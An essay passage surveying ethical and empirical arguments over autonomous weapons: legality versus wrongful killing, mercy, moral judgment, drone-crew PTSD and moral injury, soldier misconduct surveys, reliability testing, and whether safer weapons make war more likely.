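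Riesen also considers the objection that autonomous weapons might make wars more frequent, because democracies lose a reason not to fight when fewer of their soldiers die. He replies that the same is true of drones and every other technology that makes war safer, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would be different. Heller, who defends the weapons against most objections, finds this one the most persuasive, though he too sees it as an objection to modern warfare in general. He adds that critics understate it, since weapons that spare civilians would also make governments more willing to fight. That would make the problem worse if Riesen's second argument is correct.

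In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) argues that legal compliance is the wrong test, because lawful killing can still be wrongful on a massive scale. The laws of war give both sides the same permission to kill, so a soldier in an unjust invasion may lawfully kill the defenders and, within the limits of proportionality, the civilians near them. Eggert accepts that the laws are permissive for good reasons. Soldiers often cannot tell whether their cause is just, governments deceive or coerce some of them, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. But she thinks these reasons do not apply to a machine, which has no life to defend and cannot be a victim of propaganda.

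Riesen considers only just wars, which excludes Eggert's clearest examples. Some remain, because some enemy conscripts may have done nothing to lose their right to life, and the law still allows attacks on them. A defender of autonomous weapons could also point out that the people who deploy them can be deceived. Eggert answers that a good reason for letting soldiers kill doesn't automatically justify killing by machine. This is true, but the reason may still partly apply, since a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can be as mistaken about the war as a rifleman. Unlike the rifleman, the commander usually can't claim to be defending her own life, but drone pilots and artillery crews often can't either.

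Eggert suggests that until the law protects individual rights better, states could restrict autonomous weapons to targeting property or causing people only nonlethal harm, for example with sound waves. Riesen could accept either rule for many missions and still get much of what he hopes for from Canning's machine.

Shany and Shereshevsky object even to autonomous weapons that would follow the law better than people do. The laws of war permit soldiers to shoot legitimate targets but never require it. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked to him like a fellow creature and no longer like a fascist. Shooting him would have been legal, so a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have shot him.

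Suppose soldiers and machines each have a thousand lawful opportunities to kill. The machines take all of them, but the soldiers let a hundred people go. Both have perfect legal records, and Riesen's standard does not count the hundred extra deaths against the machines. Shany and Shereshevsky care about more than the number of lives. They think human dignity in war depends partly on the attacker still being able to choose to spare the target, and on the target being able to hope that he will.

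They concede that autonomous weapons could reduce suffering so dramatically that this would outweigh the objection. They also concede that the objection would weaken if engineers could build machines that hold back as people sometimes do, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. Riesen's nonlethal machine would hold back far more often than people do, but because of its program rather than anyone's choice at the time. Their objection also does not rule out supervised autonomous weapons, since they count a person who can intervene during the engagement as having meaningful control.

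### Moral judgment

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines lack the moral judgment that decisions in war require. In the Blog of the APA summary, Riesen says they assume that AI systems are built from lists of rules and that no such list can capture ethical behaviour. If so, we could never trust an autonomous weapon in battle. Riesen doubts the assumption about AI, but his main reply is that the weapons only carry out judgments that people made beforehand.

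Heller agrees and points out that some older weapons already work this way. When a helicopter crew fires a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, the torpedo seeks out any submarine within range, rather than one the crew has picked. The people who set the rules and launched the weapon made the decision to kill.

Torpedoes are an easy case because they operate where there are few civilians. Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, since the value of a target can change within minutes. Destroying a bridge might justify some civilian deaths while an enemy column is approaching it, but none once the column has crossed. A commander's morning judgment doesn't cover the afternoon unless she foresaw the change. Riesen can avoid the problem by confining weapons to short missions in stable conditions, but the weapons would then be useful in fewer places.

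In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz raise the further difficulty that engineers train AI-enabled weapons and do not merely program them. If a system learns from thousands of images what surrender looks like, nobody has written down the rule it applies. Frequent updates also make it harder to verify what the system will do. Riesen expects learning from human feedback to help develop these weapons, so he has to claim that training reliably passes on people's judgments, even in situations the trainers did not foresee. That claim is harder to test than whether a machine follows explicit instructions.

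Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow for another answer. In a passage Heller quotes, they write that cutting civilian casualties in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override the fact that a machine does not act for the right reasons. Shany and Shereshevsky make a similar concession about dramatic improvements. Neither concession would apply to a weapon that only matches the average drone crew, so Riesen's best answer to these critics requires machines that do better than people.

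### Respect and systematic killing

Some critics think that autonomous weapons wrong the people they kill, however accurate the weapons are. In work later than his article on responsibility, Sparrow argues that the rules on conduct in war rest on respect for the enemy's humanity, and that these weapons violate that respect. Sparrow concedes, in a passage Heller quotes, that we might see the robot as a tool. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who launches it and the people she intends to kill.

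But Sparrow thinks that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow takes public revulsion at killer robots as a sign that using them expresses contempt too. If people got used to autonomous weapons, as they have to long-range missiles, he would need another basis for his argument.

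Heller replies that much of modern war is already impersonal. A crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet does not see its victims as individuals, and someone about to die in a missile strike cannot know whether a person or a computer fired the missile. He thinks a victim might prefer a machine, because an accurate shot kills faster than a bayonet or a badly aimed bullet. This is a good reply to anyone who condemns autonomous weapons but accepts high-altitude bombing, though it leaves open whether using either is compatible with respect for the victims.

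Heller also accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid, and he expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law better than they do. The fair comparison is with soldiers as they are, and Riesen frames his standard of average performance in the same way. But machines should also be judged as they are, and Heller's prediction concerns weapons that do not exist yet.

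Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers often behave badly out of rage or fear, but think this account omits cold, methodical killing. They cite the Second Boer War, in which the British under Herbert Kitchener hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In systematic killing, they argue, those in charge put people into fixed categories that largely ignore whether an individual is innocent, and responsibility is spread across many people. They see the same features in autonomous weapons, and fear that these weapons will make the people who use them less restrained.

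Riesen counts diffuse responsibility as a benefit. He can fairly answer that people carried out Kitchener's campaign without robots, and that a state could program its machines to show more restraint than those soldiers did. But this answer holds only if the state wants to spare its enemies. A state with other aims could take a machine that can approach and disarm people and order it to kill them instead, and no soldier would be there to refuse.

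## What studies of soldiers, drone crews and the use of force show

"Fewer pilots and soldiers means less psychological harm," Riesen writes in his summary for the Blog of the APA. His first argument depends on this claim. His case for ranking autonomous weapons above drones also depends on drone crews already suffering a good deal, and he offers little evidence that they do. He says in a reply to a reader that drone pilots can develop PTSD as often as troops on the ground, but he cites no study.

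### Mental health among drone crews

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of all 709 drone pilots who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011 with those of all 5,256 pilots of its crewed aircraft. They looked at twelve mental health outcomes, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013). Rajiv Saini and two colleagues reviewed a range of earlier studies in 2021, and the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander (2025) quotes their conclusion in *Conscientious Centaurs*. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave five questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators with an average age of 26, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes on their screens. A recent medical review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, deals specifically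 with PTSD. These researchers compared drone crews with different groups:

| Work | Drone personnel | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 US Air Force pilots | Pilots of crewed aircraft | No significant difference in diagnoses, including PTSD |
| Saini and colleagues | Crews in several studies | People who operate crewed aircraft | More psychiatric symptoms among drone crews |
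| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | Cut-off scores for a diagnosis | Average depression and anxiety below the cut-offs |
| *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* | Operators in several studies | Some combat troops | PTSD as common among drone operators, or more common |

Only the medical review supports Riesen's remark, and only for "certain combat troops". The review describes the data as heterogeneous. Estimates of PTSD after combat range from about 4 to 17 per cent, depending on whom researchers ask, when they ask, and how they define the disorder. That range is wide enough that the same drone crews can look better or worse off than soldiers on the ground.

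The figures for drone crews vary too. The review credits Nelson and colleagues with finding that 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. Otto and Webber's figure for Air Force drone pilots was also 8.2 per cent, but it covered eight years and every outcome they counted, including marital problems that needed only counselling. If both figures are right, either Army operators fare much worse than Air Force pilots or the researchers measured different things.

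Otto and Webber's study has the strongest design of the four because it included every pilot, not just volunteers. But crewed-aircraft pilots are a poor stand-in for infantry. Drone and crewed-aircraft pilots both had fewer mental health diagnoses than people in other Air Force jobs, so a drone pilot who does as well as a crewed-aircraft pilot is doing fairly well by military standards.

Medical records miss anyone who never sees a doctor, and pilots have a reason to avoid doctors because a diagnosis can stop them flying. This may partly explain why Saini and colleagues found more symptoms among drone crews while Otto and Webber found no more diagnoses. Results also depend on who is studied. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) studied 715 Air Force drone personnel who had all witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened.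 We should expect more PTSD in that group than among all drone pilots, some of whom have never seen anyone die.

It is reasonable to conclude that drone work seriously harms some of the people who do it, but the evidence does not show that it harms them as much as ground combat harms soldiers. Riesen's remark probably overstates how much a state could gain by replacing drones.

The gain also depends on what causes the harm. Drone crews work long hours on rotating shifts, and some drive home to their families an hour after a combat mission. If the shifts cause much of the harm, changing the roster might help crews more than introducing autonomous weapons. Other explanations involve the cameras. A former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, whom Alexander quotes, said the fighting was "not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away".

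All this is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. A drone pilot chooses a target, attacks it and often watches what happens. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon would not choose the particular target but might still watch, as in Alexander's example of an operator who sends out a swarm of drones from another continent and follows it on screen. Autonomy should help operators a great deal if the harm comes from choosing targets, but if it comes from watching, autonomy will help only when nobody watches, and then nobody can stop a mistake either. Drone pilots do both, so we cannot learn from their overall rates of illness which matters more. A comparison between the people who fire and the analysts who only watch would be better evidence.

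Riesen also assumes that autonomous weapons would need fewer people. They would need fewer to choose targets, but perhaps not fewer overall. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a robotic rifleman that replaces one soldier but needs a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working. These people would be safer than the soldier and would not have to shoot anyone. But some would work near the front, and if the robot killed a child, some would know that they had loaded it.

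### Moral injury

PTSD is largely a disorder of fear, with flashbacks and a constant readiness for danger. Moral injury has more to do with guilt, shame and lost trust. By Brett Litz and colleagues' definition, it can follow from committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or even "learning about" acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs, so people far from the killing can suffer it too.

Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar argued in 2022 that sending autonomous weapons instead of people would minimise moral injury and other traumas of war, and that using them is therefore an ethical imperative. Alexander, who reports their argument, thinks they assume too quickly that operators will feel no responsibility for what the machine does. He calls his own case a theoretical exploration because his only data come from drone crews.

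Part of Riesen's case concerns the bonds soldiers form with robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders. Some held funeral-like rituals for destroyed robots, or asked technicians to repair a damaged one without replacing its parts so that it would stay the same robot. Cappuccio and Galliott helped to collect these stories. Alexander infers that an operator who thinks of a weapon as a teammate, or as an extension of herself, may feel responsible when it kills the wrong person.

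The evidence gives little support for that conclusion. These robots saved lives, and grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about what it did. The stories are stronger evidence against another of Riesen's premises. In rare cases, soldiers put themselves in danger to protect a robot from attack. Riesen says that losing a machine is not a direct moral loss, but soldiers who treat the machine as a comrade may still risk their lives for it.

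Alexander's appeal to moral luck is stronger. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we expect him to feel terrible and would think less of him if he didn't. Alexander says the owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would probably feel something similar, and so would a soldier whose autonomous weapon killed a civilian.

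Riesen can accept the example, since he claims only that autonomous weapons would reduce psychological harm. The owner of the self-driving car may well feel less guilt than if she had been driving. Alexander gives a good reason to doubt that the harm would disappear, but he does not show that it would be as great as it is now.

Moral injury could be greater with supervised weapons, though, because their operators may lack a drone pilot's power to decide whether to fire. Alexander quotes Galliott's suggestion that operators may suffer moral injury when a system takes away their power to make sure that killing is just. Time pressure would make this worse. The operators of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, can in principle stop it from firing, but they have only a split second to do so, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) point out in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons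 systems*. If a weapon aimed at people gave its supervisor as little time, she might blame herself for failing to stop a killing that nobody could have stopped.

### How people behave, and how reliable a machine must be

Arkin and others expect machines to fight more justly than people partly because machines do not get angry. Their best-known evidence is a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq from 2006. Wood gives the main figures in *The Problem with Killer Robots*:

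| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

About a tenth of each group also admitted damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically, and angry troops were seven times as likely to use unnecessary violence against non-combatants. Misconduct was one and a half to two times as common among those who had signs of depression, anxiety or acute stress, or whose unit had suffered a casualty.

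These are self-reports, and people tend to understate their own crimes, so the true share who harmed civilians may be higher than 4 or 7 per cent. But the survey counts people rather than incidents, so we can't use it to work out how many civilians they harmed or what proportion of attacks were wrongful. It also doesn't prove that anger caused the violence, because troops in the most dangerous districts may have been angrier and also had more occasions to hurt civilians.

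The survey helps Riesen's second argument more than his first. It supports his view that frightened and angry soldiers endanger civilians, and that a machine able to wait would be safer. But his definition of parity compares autonomous weapons with human-controlled systems such as drones, whereas the survey covers troops in Iraq, many of whom had seen friends die. A drone crew in Nevada may behave much better. Also, if about half of all troops would not report a comrade for an unlawful killing, official records will understate how often people break the rules, and a machine could seem worse than human soldiers only because its errors were easier to find.

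In 2023 Ukrainian pilots used drones to chase a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, around his trench until he came out with his hands raised and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but held off. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered his capture, and a drone led him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact with Anitin later said he had felt sorry for him, even though he was an enemy. Rebera and Wood (2025) retell this Wall Street Journal story in *Virtues and Rules in War*, where they argue against Sparrow's doubt that an operator can feel real compassion through a screen.

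One surrender is enough to show that a drone pilot can be merciful, but not how often pilots are, and newspapers are more likely to report an unusual rescue than a routine killing. Rebera and Wood would hold a drone pilot to a higher standard than a soldier under fire, because a pilot who is in no danger has time to think and fewer excuses for mistakes. This matters for Riesen's standard because, if safe pilots do make better decisions, matching the average drone crew is harder than matching the average soldier.

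Rebera and Wood also point out that many Ukrainian drone pilots work so close to the front that they are in almost constant danger of death, unlike the familiar image of a pilot in a bunker in Nevada. This helps Riesen's case, because for these pilots an autonomous weapon could reduce lethal risk as well. A weapon that needed no radio link could let its crew launch it and leave.

That gain would matter little if the weapon often hit the wrong people. An anti-radiation missile, for example, generally flies to the strongest radio signal it can detect and cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. It could work perfectly in a desert with only enemy radars but disastrously near a civilian airport. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* blames the user for the failure near the airport, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have predicted.

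Video of an autonomous drone hitting a tank in Ukraine would prove only that the technology can work. To test Riesen's standard, an army would have to compare the weapon's error rate with that of human pilots. Suppose that 5 per cent of human-controlled strikes are wrongful. If a machine made no wrongful attack in about 60 realistic trials, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was no higher than 5 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 trials without an error. They would need more trials if the machine made any errors, and more again for each new setting or major software update. Making the trials realistic would be harder than running enough of them, because testers can't easily stage a street crowded with frightened people, some of whom are trying to deceive the machine.

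### Are safer wars easier to start?

Even a weapon that passed every such test might do harm by making governments more willing to fight. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that voters in a democracy dislike seeing soldiers come home in coffins, so they press their representatives to control the government's use of force. If robots replace soldiers, voters care less, parliaments exert less control and governments act alone. "Democratically unchecked military operations" then become more likely, and some of them will be illegal. As an example of the restraint that might be lost, they cite Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack the Assad regime after the public and legislators opposed them.

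The example doesn't fit the argument very well. The British poll that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite found that two-thirds of people opposed strikes, which would have put far fewer soldiers at risk than an invasion. People evidently had reasons to object other than the risk to soldiers, and those reasons might also apply to a war fought by robots. Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that not every autonomous weapon is destabilising, and that narrower restrictions might deal with many of the dangers. They would permit Iron Dome, for example.

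Riesen replies that drones and other safer weapons raise the same worry about making war too easy. This may satisfy people who accept Strawser's defence of drones, but not someone who thinks drones have made war too easy as well. He also asks critics for evidence that autonomous weapons would be different, yet his own first argument implies that they would be. If autonomous weapons relieve soldiers of burdens that drones leave in place, they also remove more of the harm that might deter a country from going to war. He could still answer that voters notice soldiers' deaths much more than they notice PTSD, in which case the extra effect would be small.

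Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, examine whether the objection follows from just war theory's rules on when a state may go to war. One rule requires the good a war will do to be proportionate to its total harm. Blanchard and Taddeo think nobody can work out how a new weapon would change that balance over a series of future wars, since each war affects the length and severity of the next. They add that precise weapons do not make a war proportionate, because proportionality depends on the war's aims and all the harm it causes. Another rule makes war a last resort. A government that attacks before properly considering the alternatives acts unjustly whatever weapons it uses, and the fault lies with its leaders.

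This is right about the rules, but it does not address the worry about behaviour. Burglary is equally wrong whether or not a door is locked, but people still have good reason to lock their doors. Blanchard and Taddeo accept that autonomous weapons might in practice lead to more wars. They also mention Kosovo, where NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its crews. Critics accused NATO of shifting risk onto civilians and of going to war before it had exhausted the alternatives.

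Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that casualties restrain aggressors much. The United States could conquer Barbados or the Bahamas almost without loss, but doesn't because the political, economic and moral consequences would be too severe. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Wood thinks that autonomous weapons would mainly encourage humanitarian interventions, in which a state has little to gain and the deaths of a few soldiers can end public support. After nineteen American servicemen died in Somalia, neither the United States nor the UN stepped in to stop the genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. Bill Clinton later estimated that intervention could have saved 300,000 of them.

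Rwanda is a powerful example, but it supports part of the objection. If nineteen deaths could keep the United States out of a war it should have fought, then fear of casualties can also keep states out of wars they should not fight. Wood has to show that this fear mostly prevents wars that should be fought. His examples of Barbados and Russia help, but they are extreme cases: a war that nobody wants and a government that seems indifferent to its losses. The difficult cases are those in between, where a democratic government is tempted to attack and could describe almost any attack as humanitarian.

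Wood also argues that autonomous weapons offer an alternative to war. NATO countries sent Ukraine arms but no troops because they feared that Russia would escalate. Wood thinks that advanced autonomous weapons could help Ukraine nearly as much as foreign soldiers would, without bringing another country into the war. He also thinks they would suit an army short of people because they need fewer operators. Much of this argument supports sending weapons of any kind. Autonomy adds most where trained operators are scarce, but it adds less if the weapons need as many technicians as the robotic rifleman does.

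Survey experiments could test part of this dispute. Researchers would describe the same military mission to randomly chosen groups of voters and vary only whether ground troops, drones or autonomous weapons would carry it out. The comparison between drones and autonomous weapons matters most for answering Riesen, because he already grants a difference between drones and ground troops. The experiments would also have to include unjust missions, because Wood would count it as a benefit if voters became more willing to support just wars but not unjust ones.
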